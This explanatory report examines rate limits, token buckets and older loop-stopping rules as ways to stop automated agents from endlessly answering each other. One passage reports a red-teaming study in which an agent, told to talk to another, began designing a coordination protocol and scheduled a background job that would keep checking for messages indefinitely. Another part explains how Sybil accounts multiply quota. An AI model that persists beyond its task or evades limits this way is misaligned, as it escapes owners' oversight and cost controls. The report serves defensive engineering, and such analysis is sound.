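# Rate limits and throttling as speed controls on traffic between automated agents

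## What rate limits are and why they matter between automated agents

A rate limit is a cap on how much one identified sender may send to a service in a given time, for example 60 requests a minute. Websites, email providers, stock exchanges and the companies that sell access to language models all set rate limits. A service throttles traffic when it delays or refuses whatever exceeds the cap.

Some of that traffic now comes from agents. An agent is a program that decides for itself what to send or do next, today usually using a language model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent slightly more narrowly, as a program powered by a language model and able to plan and act over several rounds in pursuit of a goal.

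Agents also write to one another. *Como uma IA conversa com a outra* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, explains that a program delivers one model's answer to the other as a new message, with the earlier conversation attached if necessary, and returns the reply the same way. Larger groups of agents can use shared standards such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced and which has more than 150 supporters according to its host, the Linux Foundation. In one playful use in September 2026, a group of founders and investors in New York had dinner while 14 of their agents held a parallel party in a chatroom. The organiser, Dorothy Chang, ended the agents' chat after 30 minutes. According to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, one of her worries is that agents can post so much that they crash a site.

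### Requests, keys and the reply "429"

A program sends requests to a service through an API (application programming interface). Each request is for one action, such as fetching an order, posting a message or writing a reply. The program usually attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the sender to the service. A service that limits each sender has to identify them so that it can count their requests separately. The allowance a rate limit gives to one identity is called its quota.

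When a sender goes over its quota, a web server can refuse the request with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the internet standard that defines the code, gives the example of a site that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour. The refusal may include a line called Retry-After, which states how many seconds to wait (3,600 in the example). The standard allows a server to count requests for a single page or across a group of servers, and to identify the user by login credentials or by a cookie. Answering every excess request during an attack uses up resources, so the standard also allows the server to drop the connection instead of sending a 429.

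Servers also have no standard way yet to announce a quota before a sender exceeds it. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026) propose one in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft standard, so that well-behaved programs can slow down in time. They warn that such announcements do not prevent anyone from sending. A 429 response does not either. The service declines to act on the request, and what the sending program does next depends on how its owner built it.

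### Two agents that answer every message

Suppose an online shop and a parcel carrier each run a customer-service agent that answers every message it receives. When a parcel goes missing, the shop's agent asks the carrier's agent where it is. The carrier's agent promises to look into it and asks whether the shop needs anything else. The shop's agent says thank you and asks for news when there is any, the carrier's agent confirms, and so on. The exchange continues because neither agent has a rule for leaving a message unanswered. This is a runaway loop, in which each automatic message triggers another and nothing ends the exchange.

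Two clerks in the same position would hardly cause a problem. If each took four hours to answer, they would exchange two messages in a working day and none at night, and one of them would stop after the second round of thanks. Their slowness would limit the traffic and give somebody time to notice that the conversation was over. Agents that answer in ten seconds exchange six messages a minute, or 8,640 a day. Between six o'clock on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, they would exchange more than 22,000, quite possibly before anyone in either office looked.

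Ordinary customer-service software already contains half of this loop. In *Messaging/procedures*, a thread on the user forum of the software company Zendesk, a user explained in January 2026 how an automatic reply could mark a case as solved too early, so that the customer's next message triggered the same reply again. A human customer gives up after a few rounds, but a customer's agent might keep replying.

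Replacing people with agents removes other checks on an exchange besides the limit of human speed. Companies usually transfer a case to a human when their agent's confidence drops, the customer sounds angry or the conversation starts to repeat itself. tianpan.co's *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, argues that these triggers fail when the customer is also a machine, because both sides keep producing fluent, plausible and even-tempered messages. *Echoing*, by Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, makes a related point from experiments with more than 2,500 conversations between agents. Without people to ground and steer a conversation, agents can abandon their assigned roles and start to mirror their partners.

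Some evidence suggests that models do not reliably end such exchanges themselves. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models received only each other's output. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing similar text. The setup was artificial, since the models had no task and all their outputs were cut off at 50 tokens, often mid-sentence. A token is the unit of text, about a word or less, that providers use to count and bill model use.

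Shapira and colleagues tested agents under more realistic conditions. They ran the agents on their own virtual machines for two weeks, with email accounts and a shared chat server, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. One researcher, who owned neither of the two agents, told each to reply to the other's posts with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens before the owner intervened. By then the agents had started designing a coordination protocol, and one had scheduled a background job to check for the other's messages indefinitely. The researcher had asked for a loop, so the case does not show how often loops arise by accident. In another attempt, one of the agents mistook its own messages for those of a twin, and that exchange ended by itself after about six minutes.

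How dangerous a loop is depends first on its loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies the number of messages. The simplest way to count a trip is from a message to the replies it triggers. If the two agents answered only messages that contain a question, and half of all messages did, each message would trigger half a reply on average. The loop gain would then be one half, and an exchange would end after about two messages on average, counting the opening one. In the missing-parcel case, every message triggers exactly one reply, so the gain is one and the traffic stays constant. If each agent also sent a separate confirmation with every answer, and the other side answered confirmations as well, each message would trigger two more and the gain would be two. The tenth round would contain 1,024 messages and, at ten seconds a round, would arrive in under two minutes.

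Group chats can raise the gain further. *When agents share a channel*, a post on a developer blog, calls the two-party version "ping-pong" and contrasts it with a "broadcast storm", in which every agent in a channel answers every message. With five agents, each agent's message triggers four more.

### Four things a limit can cap

People use "rate limit" loosely for several kinds of cap, and these do very different things to the shop and the carrier.

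A rate limit, in the strict sense, is a cap on speed. The software company n8n, whose product automates office workflows, offers one for its API. Its *Rate limits* page gives a default of 600 write requests a minute for each key, once an administrator has turned the limits on. The shop's agent sends three messages a minute, half a percent of that allowance, so it would never reach the limit. A much stricter cap of one message a minute for each agent would reduce the pair's traffic from 8,640 messages a day to 2,880, but would never stop it. A speed cap doesn't limit total volume because it doesn't limit how long the traffic continues.

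The nine-day exchange averaged fewer than five tokens a minute. The smallest output allowance in the standard tables of Anthropic's *Rate limits* is 100,000 tokens a minute, more than 20,000 times as much. The two agents ran on another company's model, so the comparison only indicates scale, but their exchange was too slow to reach any plausible speed cap.

A service can also cap the number of simultaneous requests. Polli and colleagues include concurrent requests among their units of quota, along with the number of requests and bytes. This cap protects a server from too many clients at once, and it would restrain a broadcast storm, where many messages are in progress together. Even a cap of one would not stop the loop about the missing parcel, because that loop has only one message in transit at a time.

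Caps on total volume come closer to stopping the loop. In one example from Polli and colleagues, a server allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, so a sender at full speed uses up its daily quota in ten minutes. The shop's agent would reach 1,000 messages after about five and a half hours. But the quota renews the next day, and the exchange can resume if either program has kept the message that the service refused. A daily quota is therefore a speed cap with a long window, and only an allowance that does not renew ends a loop.

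Toolkits for building agents include such allowances. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, raises an error and stops an agent that reaches a maximum number of turns, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) finds similar bounds in other widely used toolkits. The paper's central observation is that a loop becomes endless when no effective bound covers its feedback path. The shop's toolkit may well count turns, but if every incoming message starts a new run, the count resets each time and the bound doesn't cover the part of the loop that passes through the carrier.

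The last kind of limit caps spending. Anthropic limits customers on its lowest standard tier to $500 a month and pauses their API use until the next month if they reach that maximum. If each reply cost the carrier two cents (an assumed figure), its agent would spend about $86 a day on the loop and reach the maximum on the sixth day. The pause would stop the loop and everything else the carrier runs on the same account, because the maximum applies to the whole organisation.

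A program can confuse these caps because Anthropic sends a 429 both for excessive speed and for an exhausted monthly budget. The budget error never includes a Retry-After header. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists separate errors for sending too fast, running out of prepaid credit and reaching a spend limit. An agent that responds to every 429 by waiting a moment and trying again could keep retrying until the end of the month.

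### One owner, ten agents

All of these caps, except the turn counts inside a toolkit, apply to an identity, and one owner can hold several identities. If a service allows each registered agent 60 messages a minute, an owner who registers ten agents under unrelated names can send 600. Each of the ten is a Sybil identity, meaning one of several identities that the same party controls and presents as separate. If the owner declares all ten, they are not Sybil identities, and the service can count them together.

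Whether an owner has to disguise its agents as unrelated users to get more quota depends on what the service counts. n8n counts each key separately, even when the same user holds both, so an owner can openly double the allowance by adding a second key. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes limits on organisations and on projects within them, and Anthropic also counts by organisation. When a service counts by organisation, ten agents with ten keys in one organisation share one quota, and an owner who wants ten quotas needs ten accounts that look unrelated. How well the limit holds depends on how much money, time and effort each additional account takes.

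Counting by organisation means one runaway agent can use up the quota it shares with the other nine. Anthropic lets customers contain this by setting lower limits for separate workspaces within an organisation.

### Why services set limits

OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: to prevent abuse such as deliberate flooding, to give all customers fair access, and to manage the load on its servers. Anthropic wants to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and adds fair distribution and protection against accidental overspending. Polli and colleagues also mention overload and fair distribution, along with monetisation. None of them lists agents that keep triggering each other, so if a rate limit slows such a loop, it does so as a by-product.

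The origin of the limits explains some of their weaknesses as brakes. A typical limiter counts one sender's requests to one service and has no record of the conversation they belong to. Three messages a minute from the shop therefore count as light, ordinary use under the carrier's limiter. Operators also set quotas to suit their servers' capacity, which can be thousands of times what a sensible exchange about a parcel requires. The draft by Polli and colleagues includes a special reply for request patterns that suggest unintentional or malicious behaviour, but leaves each server to identify those patterns.

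This by-product can still be useful, because many services already have rate limits, and the limits work without any understanding of why the traffic arrives. If each message triggered two others, the shop and the carrier would exceed even n8n's 600 writes a minute within two minutes, and the refusals would begin long before anyone had diagnosed a loop. To judge rate limits as brakes on agents, we need to know how well they damp loops and how far extra identities, shared or stolen keys, and unequal quotas undermine them.

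## How token buckets and other limiters count

A server can enforce a cap of "60 requests a minute" in several ways. It could let all 60 through in the first second or require a gap of one second between them. It could start a new count every minute or continuously count the requests from the last 60 seconds. It could refuse the 61st request or make it wait. These choices determine how large a burst of agent messages gets through before the limit applies.

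### The token bucket

Anthropic uses one of the best-known limiters, the token bucket. The server keeps an imaginary bucket for each sender. Engineers usually call its contents tokens, but "permits" is clearer here, because a token is also a unit of text. The server follows these steps:

1. It adds permits to the bucket at a fixed refill rate, r, until the bucket reaches its capacity, b. A full bucket gains nothing more.
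2. When a request arrives, it checks whether the bucket holds enough permits. In the simplest case each request costs one.
3. If there are enough, it removes them and lets the request through.
4. If there are too few, it leaves the bucket unchanged and refuses or delays the request.

The server can store the number of permits left and the time of the last update, then calculate the refill when the next request arrives, so it doesn't need to add permits one by one.

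The two settings limit the traffic in any interval of length T. The bucket holds at most b permits when the interval begins, and the server adds at most rT during it. Each unit of traffic uses one permit, so at most b + rT units can pass.

With a refill rate of r = 10 a second and a capacity of b = 50, a token bucket allows at most 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 requests in a minute. The maximum in a single second is 60, six times the refill rate. In an hour it is 36,050, barely more than the 36,000 allowed by the refill alone. Capacity therefore matters for short bursts, while the refill rate matters over longer periods. A sender that has emptied the bucket must send nothing for five seconds to regain the full burst.

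Published caps often give the rate without the bucket's capacity. If "60 a minute" means a refill of one a second and a capacity of 60, a sender with a full bucket can get 120 requests through in the first minute. With a capacity of one, the maximum is 61, and two requests in quick succession exceed the limit. Anthropic warns customers that it might apply a limit of 60 a minute as one a second, so a short burst can fail even when the total for the minute is low.

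A token bucket with too small a capacity can shut out a well-behaved program completely. A client using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call outside tools, has to open a session and then usually asks for the list of tools before it uses one. According to nate (2026), in *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit*, a post on the blog of the gateway vendor Zuplo, one of Amazon's MCP servers accepted only about one request every 15 seconds from each internet address. It accepted the client's first message but refused the second, so the client treated the server as down. The fault was gone by April 2026. A token bucket with a capacity of three would have let the opening sequence through without raising the long-run rate.

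### Leaky buckets and windows

A leaky bucket is a token bucket in reverse. Each accepted request adds one unit of water, the water drains at rate r, and the server refuses any request that would make the bucket overflow. The water level equals the number of tokens missing from a token bucket with the same settings, so both methods accept exactly the same requests. Engineers also use the name "leaky bucket" for a queue that holds requests and releases them at a steady rate. If 50 requests arrive together and r is 10 a second, the first kind of leaky bucket lets all 50 through immediately if it has room for them, while the queue takes about five seconds to release them.

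The generic cell rate algorithm comes from an older type of telecommunications network that carries data in small cells of equal size. It makes the same decisions as a token bucket but stores only one time for each sender, which is when the next request would be due if the sender spaced its requests evenly, in this case a tenth of a second apart. The server accepts an early request if it is early by no more than a set tolerance. After accepting a request, the server moves the due time a tenth of a second later, counting from the present if the due time has already passed. A tolerance of 4.9 seconds corresponds to a capacity of 50, because the 50th request in a burst is 4.9 seconds early.

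A fixed window is simpler still. The server counts requests until the window ends, then starts again from zero. With a cap of 100 a minute, a sender can make 100 requests in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next, so 200 get through in about two seconds. n8n uses fixed windows of 60 seconds, so its default of 600 writes could allow almost 1,200 around a boundary. Sentry, a company that tracks software errors, also describes fixed windows for its general API in *Rate Limits*.

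A sliding window removes the boundary. For each new request, the server counts the requests it has accepted in the last 60 seconds and refuses the new one if there are already 100. An exact version must store the time of every request accepted in that window, which is more work than updating one number. Vaam's *Rate limits*, the documentation of a service that chat assistants can use as a tool, lists sliding windows of a minute and an hour.

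Here is what each method would do with a nominal cap of 100 requests a minute:

| Limiter | What the server stores for each sender | Most requests in a quick burst | Most in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, capacity 100 | Permits left and a time | 100 | 200 |
| Token bucket, capacity 10 | Permits left and a time | 10 | 110 |
| Leaky bucket as a queue | The waiting requests | 1 | About 100 |
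| Fixed window | A count and the end of the window | 200, around a boundary | 200 |
| Sliding window, exact | Up to 100 times | 100 | 100 |

A token bucket with a capacity of 100 lets through as many requests in its worst minute as a fixed window, which is often criticized for the bursts it allows at its boundary. The bucket only spreads the second hundred over that minute. An operator who wants to hold back sudden bursts from agents has to choose a small capacity, whatever the method.

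### Refusing the excess or making it wait

Network engineers distinguish policing, in which the server refuses or discards excess traffic, from shaping, in which it delays the excess until it fits the limit. The sending program detects a failure under policing and has to handle it, but under shaping it may detect only a slow reply. If the parcel carrier's server held each message for 20 seconds, the shop's agent would get its answers later and keep sending thank-you messages in response.

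Shaping also needs a second limit, on the length of the queue. If 12 requests arrive each second and the queue releases 10 each second, 1,200 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new arrival has to wait two minutes. The server therefore has to refuse new requests when the queue is full.

Web APIs mostly use policing, refusing excess requests with a 429 reply whose Retry-After header tells the client how long to wait. With a token bucket, the server calculates the wait by dividing the number of missing permits by the refill rate. With a fixed window, it gives the time left until the window ends. This can send every refused client back at the same moment, so n8n advises clients to add a random delay of up to five seconds.

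Services differ on whether a refused request uses up quota. At n8n it doesn't, so a program that keeps sending gets through as soon as the next window opens. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that retries too often can keep itself locked out for longer. GitHub warns in *Rate limits for the REST API* that programs that keep sending while over the limit may be banned.

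A program can avoid refusals if it knows how much quota remains and when it resets, but services report the reset time in different formats. n8n and GitHub give it in seconds since 1970, Anthropic gives a date and time, and OpenAI gives a duration such as "6m0s". An agent that uses all four services needs code for three formats.

The draft standard by Polli and colleagues would replace these with two lines in the server's reply. RateLimit-Policy gives the rule, for example 100 requests per 60 seconds. RateLimit gives what is left, for example 50 requests for the next 30 seconds. The server may lower the remaining quota at any time, and Retry-After overrides it when a reply contains both. The draft leaves the choice of limiter to the server. It comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards. Polli and colleagues published the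 latest version listed there in May 2026, and it expires in November unless they renew it.

According to nate, MCP's November 2025 rules for sending messages over the web assign status codes to several errors, but 429 is not among them. MCP servers can still send a 429 because they use ordinary web connections, but MCP doesn't specify how a client should react.

### Requests, tokens, connections and money

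The simplest unit is the request, which works well when all requests take about the same amount of computation, but requests to language models don't. A sender allowed 300 requests a minute could send 300 thank-you notes of 50 tokens each, for a total of 15,000 tokens. It could also send 300 documents of 100,000 tokens each, and the model would have to process 30 million tokens. A request counter would record the same use in both cases.

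A customer can also reach the request limit long before the token limit. OpenAI gives the example of a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would use up the request limit but just over one percent of the token limit.

Long conversations between agents make the request count even more misleading. An agent's program often sends the earlier conversation along with each new message. If every message has 100 tokens, the model reads about 1,000 tokens at the tenth message and 100,000 at the thousandth. The shop and the carrier would still each send three messages a minute, but each message would require the model to read more tokens than the last, until the conversation no longer fit in its context window.

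Model providers therefore count tokens as well as requests. Anthropic has separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. On its lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and two million input tokens a minute and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. But the input limit normally excludes text read from a cache, where the provider keeps text from earlier requests. If 80 percent of the input comes from the cache, the customer can send ten million input tokens a minute under a limit of two million. Much of the repeated history in a runaway loop could therefore escape the token limit, though the customer would still pay a reduced price for it.

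Tokens are also hard to limit in advance, because nobody knows how long a reply will be until the model has written it. OpenAI counts the maximum reply length that the sender allows, or its estimate of the tokens in the request if that is larger. A sender that allows 4,000 tokens and receives 50 still uses 4,000 tokens of its limit. Anthropic ignores the declared maximum and counts output tokens as the model produces them.

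Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a third approach. On August 6, 2026, it added rate limits to a gateway between agents and the models and tools they use, according to Kamino (2026) in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* says the gateway estimates the input before it forwards a request and records the actual total only after the reply is complete. A sender can exceed the limit in the meantime. Suppose a caller with an allowance of 50,000 tokens a minute submits 20 short questions together, and each answer runs to 10,000 tokens. The gateway would forward all 20 because their estimated input is small, then record 200,000 tokens, four times the allowance.

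The AWS gateway can also cap simultaneous requests, which it calls connections. A request occupies a slot from acceptance until the reply is complete, so the number of requests a service can handle depends on how long replies take. With 100 slots, it can handle 12,000 half-second requests a minute, but only 100 one-minute requests. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, the announcement of the new limits, argues that customers need to limit requests, tokens and connections. A retry loop produces many requests, difficult reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research session can hold a connection open with little traffic.

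GitHub approximates the work each request takes in another way, by assigning it points. It counts most requests that read data as one point and most that change something as five, and allows 900 points a minute per REST API endpoint. It also caps the processor time that a user's requests take. In its GraphQL API, a single query can ask for a lot of data, so GitHub assigns points to each query and gives users 5,000 points an hour, according to *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*.

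Measuring in money makes all these costs comparable, but limits on spending are the slowest to respond because they usually cover a month. Exhausting a budget does not always produce a 429 error. Anthropic normally returns a 400 when customers reach a spending cap they set for themselves below Anthropic's own.

Providers have also begun to limit how fast traffic grows. Anthropic lets a customer's use of a model rise only a fixed step above the customer's recent per-minute peak. OpenAI advises customers that have reached one million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing tenfold takes almost an hour and a half. A loop whose traffic doubles every ten seconds would grow 64-fold in one minute, so it could trigger a growth limit well before it reached the ordinary cap.

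### Whose bucket it is

Every limiter assigns each request to a bucket. n8n keeps one bucket for each key. Vaam counts by user, so all of a user's keys share one allowance, and it also limits each internet address. GitHub counts by user too once a program has logged in, and all the user's apps and access keys share an allowance of 5,000 requests an hour. Some corporate apps have a higher limit of 15,000, but their requests still count against the user's other programs. If such an app makes 10,000 requests in an hour, the user's own scripts have no requests left for that hour.

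Counting by internet address requires no login, and GitHub uses it to limit anonymous requests to 60 an hour. dbt, whose software prepares business data, allows each address 5,000 requests a minute to its MCP server, according to its *API rate limits*. An address only roughly identifies a sender, because everyone in an office may share one and a single owner may have many, which matters when someone creates extra identities on purpose.

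The choice matters more when one person runs several agents. nate was using a single agent to search a busy code repository when GitHub began refusing its requests after about two minutes. GitHub's MCP server had no limit of its own, so each tool call counted toward his limit of 5,000 requests an hour. The agent alone would have needed to make about 42 requests a second to reach that limit in two minutes. It seems more likely that other programs had already used some of the 5,000, or that the agent had reached one of GitHub's shorter-term limits. nate also quotes a support case in which one user's hourly count rose from 2,995 to 4,192 within seconds while an editor extension was using the server.

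Sentry's MCP server allows each user 60 requests in 60 seconds, according to nate, who cites a user's report that three or four parallel runs could exhaust this within seconds. The quota isn't divided among a user's agents. Suppose three agents each send 15 requests a minute, an equal share for four agents, while the fourth is stuck in a loop and sends ten a second. If the count restarts every minute, the four use up all 60 requests in under six seconds. The looping agent gets about 56 of them, and the other three get one or two each. The limit protects Sentry's servers, but it also lets one faulty agent block the other three until the count restarts.

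Separate buckets can limit the damage from a runaway agent. Buildkite, which automates software testing, gives each user 50 requests a minute through its MCP server, separate from the organisation's ordinary quota, according to its *Remote MCP server rate limits*. A runaway agent can then block its owner's other agents but not the rest of the company. Senso's *What is the rate limit?* instead describes a shared limit of 60 requests a minute for each key, counted across the customer's whole fleet of programs, so starting more copies of an agent adds no quota.

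AWS lets customers define their own buckets by grouping traffic by up to ten properties, such as the caller's identity and the tool it is calling (*Add rate limits to a gateway*).

None of these buckets corresponds to a single task, such as finding one missing parcel. A limit on each task would be best suited to stopping a runaway loop, because it could be strict without restricting an agent's other work. The August announcement from AWS includes a similar rule, which adds up what an agent has spent in a session and blocks the next purchase when the budget runs out. For the shop and the carrier, this total would have the same weakness as a turn count, because it would reset if each incoming message opened a new session.

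### Several limits on several servers

Services usually combine limits. n8n counts each request toward one total for the key and another for the function it uses, and refuses the request if either total has reached its limit. A request to the AWS gateway must also pass every limit that applies to it, including those AWS sets to protect itself.

Combining a fast bucket with a slow one allows a busy spell of ordinary work but still restrains a loop that continues at speed. Suppose the earlier bucket, with a capacity of 50 and ten permits a second, is combined with one that has a capacity of 1,000 and one permit a second. A sender can keep up ten requests a second for almost two minutes before the slow bucket empties and limits it to one a second. In ten minutes it can make at most 1,600 requests, compared with 6,050 under the fast bucket alone.

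Counting becomes less exact when many servers share the work. If five servers each enforce a cap of 100 requests a minute, a sender whose requests reach all five can get 500 through. Giving each server a fifth of the cap is too strict for a program that stays connected to one server, because it gets only 20. n8n's main servers avoid both problems by keeping one shared count for each key in Redis, a fast database.

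A shared count can still go wrong. If the limit is 100, two servers may read a count of 99 at the same moment, each accept another request, and together let through 101. The database can prevent this by checking and raising the count in a single step. The operator also has to decide whether to refuse or accept all requests if the database fails. Refusing them would make the whole service unavailable, while accepting them would remove the limit.

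By default, AWS lets a request through if its rate-limit service is unavailable or the gateway can't tell which bucket the request belongs to. AWS tells customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. Changes to a limit can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway, so a runaway agent sending ten requests a second may get another 300 through after an operator sets its rate to zero.

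## Loops between automatic programs and the rules that stopped them

Programs were answering each other in endless loops long before anyone connected them to language models. Engineers ended most of these loops by marking messages as automatic, forbidding replies to them, or counting how many times programs had passed a message on, and few of their rules limited speed.

### Out-of-office replies

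Suppose two colleagues, Anna and Ben, go on holiday in the same week and each switches on an automatic reply. Anna's last email reaches Ben after he has left, so his program replies that he is away. Anna's program then sends its own reply to Ben, and the two programs can continue until somebody comes back. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard for such programs, starts from the rule that a program must never blindly answer every message it receives.

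The standard's main remedy is to mark automatic replies with the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in the header, the block of technical information at the top of an email. Programs should not send automatic replies to messages with this mark. Ben's program would mark its reply, and Anna's would not answer it. But if Anna's program neither marks its replies nor checks for the mark, Ben's can't distinguish her automatic replies from ordinary email, and the loop continues.

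Another of Moore's rules works even if only one of the two programs follows it. A program should send the same out-of-office notice to the same person at most once every several days, with a recommended default of seven. Ben's program would answer Anna's first message and ignore the rest for a week. This extremely strict rate limit ends the exchange only because Ben's program discards the extra replies instead of saving them to send later.

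A program can also send its reply with an empty return address, which leaves the other program nowhere to send an answer.

These rules suit holiday notices much better than they suit the shop and the carrier from the first section. The carrier's agent can't limit itself to one reply a week, because the shop needs every answer and each one is different. If both agents followed the Auto-Submitted rule, the carrier's agent wouldn't answer the first question about the parcel, because a program wrote it. Moore allows for services that accept email from other programs. He requires any program that directs replies to another automatic program to prevent loops, but leaves the method to its developer.

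An earlier IETF draft of the Auto-Submitted line had an extra value, "inter-application", followed by a loop count, which is closer to what agents need. Programs could answer each other while the count rose, and the recipient was responsible for stopping the loop. Moore's standard, which simplified an earlier draft, has no such count.

### Chat bots that may not answer a notice

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a chat system that dates from 1988, has two commands for sending ordinary text, PRIVMSG and NOTICE. Their messages look much the same to a human reader, but the 1993 standard by Oikarinen and Reed forbids automatic replies to a NOTICE. If a bot answers every PRIVMSG with a NOTICE, an exchange with another bot ends after one reply. The rule also covers servers, so a server does not send back an error message when it can't deliver a NOTICE.

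The rule about notices still depends on a bot's developer choosing the right command, because two bots that answer each PRIVMSG with another PRIVMSG can continue forever without breaking it. Like the email mark, a NOTICE allows only one automatic answer, which is too few for two agents that need to agree on something.

### Counting hops

Two internet routers with wrong entries in their routing tables can pass the same packet back and forth, creating a loop without any replies. To limit such loops, every packet carries a hop limit, a number called the time to live (TTL). NCSC Ireland's *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report* explains that each router lowers this number by one before forwarding the packet, and discards the packet when the number reaches zero. A packet that starts with a TTL of 64 can therefore travel between the two routers for at most 64 hops, however fast they are.

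Email has a similar count, but it goes up instead of down. Each mail server that handles a message, or hop, adds a line called Received to its header, and a server can refuse a message that has too many of these lines. This stops messages from circulating endlessly between two mailing lists that contain each other's addresses. According to O'Reilly's *Sendmail, 3rd Edition*, the mail program sendmail allows 25 hops by default, but 50 or more would be a better limit. Some legitimate messages have 20 or more Received lines, so 25 leaves little room.

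Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, calls hop counting "a weapon of last resort". A hop limit guarantees that a loop ends, but the loop can do enormous damage first if the traffic doubles at every hop. In Bernstein's extreme example, a user has three email accounts and wants every message to arrive in all of them, so he sets each account to forward its mail to the other two. Each copy of a message then produces two more, a loop gain of two. With a hop limit of 50, the original sender would receive 2<sup>50</sup> failure notices, about 1.1 quadrillion. Even sendmail's limit of 25 would allow roughly 34 million by the same calculation.

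When an address forwards a message, Bernstein's own mail program, qmail, adds that address to the message in a line called Delivered-To. If the message comes back, qmail sees the address in that line and does not forward the message again. In the example, the sender would receive only a few failure notices if at least two of the three servers did this. If only one did, the sender would receive a few hundred, given typical hop limits.

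Both methods require programs to leave the earlier lines in place. Cisco, whose mail gateway stops any message with 100 Received lines, says that removing those lines is a common cause of runaway loops. An automatic reply has the same effect because it is usually a new message whose count starts from zero. Hop counts therefore catch messages that programs forward in a circle but generally miss two programs that keep replying to each other. The turn counts discussed earlier fail in the same way when each incoming message starts a new run.

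### Servers that answer errors with errors

Two old internet services provide an early example of a loop that hop limits don't catch. The echo service returns whatever it receives, and the character generator, or chargen, answers any packet with a stream of characters. Both can use UDP, a basic method of sending packets without first opening a connection, which makes the sender's address easy to forge. If someone forges a packet so that it appears to come from one service and sends it to the other, the two start answering each other. Each answer is a new packet with a full hop limit. CERT Coordination Center's *UDP Port Denial-of-Service Attack* (1996), a warning from a team that coordinated responses to computer attacks, described reports of programs that set off these loops.

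The remedy was to switch off both services. The CERT Coordination Center observed that hardly anyone needed them, and also recommended blocking them at the network's edge. These measures worked in this case, but they are no use for services that people rely on.

In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) studied nine network protocols, including DNS, which finds the internet address that belongs to a name; NTP, which sets computers' clocks; and TFTP, which transfers files. They found loops in some of them. Some servers respond to an error message with an error message of their own, so a single error can start two such servers exchanging errors indefinitely.

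The researchers sent servers a few harmless test messages and grouped the answers by meaning. They then sent examples from each group back to the servers to learn which answer each kind of message triggered. They graphed these responses and searched the graph for cycles. To test the loops, they relayed messages between sampled pairs of servers through their own computer and counted a loop as confirmed once it exceeded 25 packets. About 95 percent of the sampled NTP pairs passed this test, as did 85 percent of the TFTP pairs and 70 percent of the DNS pairs. Pan and colleagues put the number of vulnerable servers at about 296,000. CISPA said in its announcement, *Loop DoS*, that it knew of no real attack that had used these loops.

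Rules against answering errors already existed, but many servers did not follow them. The TFTP standard states that a server should not acknowledge an error message, yet in all nine kinds of TFTP loop the researchers found, servers answered error messages with more error messages.

A server also can't follow such a rule if it doesn't recognise the error. In a local test, Pan and colleagues started a loop between a DNS server and a TFTP server. Each treated the other's error message as a malformed request and replied with another error. They therefore suggest that servers not reply to messages they can't read. A do-not-reply mark for agents would have the same weakness if one company's agents used a mark that another company's agents didn't recognise.

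When a test loop started but ended before 25 packets, Pan and colleagues mostly attributed this to a rate limit on one of the servers, which had dropped a packet and left the other server with nothing to answer. But they warn that a limit may only slow a loop, that slow DNS lookups can keep a loop under the limit, and that an attacker can start a new loop whenever one ends. Their equipment passed on no more than three packets a second for each address, so the tests don't show how many loops would have hit a limit at full speed.

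### Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

On Wikipedia, programs can form a loop without sending each other messages. Volunteers run bots for routine work such as repairing links and removing vandalism, and one bot sometimes reverts, or undoes, another's edit. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes, Floridi and Yasseri examined reverts from Wikipedia's first ten years. They found pairs of bots that had undone each other's edits for years, often with long gaps between reverts. A cap on edits per minute would not have affected exchanges this slow.

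Geiger and Halfaker examined the bots' activity more closely in a reply later the same year, and concluded that most of the reverts were not conflicts. For example, suppose page A redirects readers to page B, and a human editor renames B to C. A bot then updates A to redirect to C. If another editor later reverses the renaming, a second bot points A back to B. This counts as a revert because it restores the earlier version of A, but both bots were responding to changes made by people and did what their operators wanted.

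Many other reverts involved links between Wikipedia's language editions, which bots had maintained separately in each edition. In 2013, Wikipedia moved these links to a shared database, Wikidata. The bots no longer had to copy them from edition to edition, and reverts between bots fell sharply. No rule about bots' replies or speed was necessary, because the task that had brought them into contact was gone.

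The disagreement matters for detecting loops between agents automatically. A program that counted reverts would have reported the redirect bots as fighting, and blocking them would have left readers with broken redirects. Geiger and Halfaker had to look at why each bot made its edit to tell a loop from routine maintenance.

### Rules on today's platforms

GitHub, where programmers store and edit code together, lets customers run automatic workflows when something happens in a project, such as a new bug report. Some of these workflows use agents. A workflow that starts with every new bug report and also writes bug reports could start itself over and over. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a rule against this, under which posts from the workflows' own bot account do not trigger other workflows.

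GitHub's rule resembles the IRC rule, but it does not rely on the bots to cooperate. GitHub runs the account and starts the workflows, so it can enforce the rule itself. The protection does not apply if an agent posts with its owner's personal key, because GitHub then treats the post as the owner's and lets it trigger workflows as usual.

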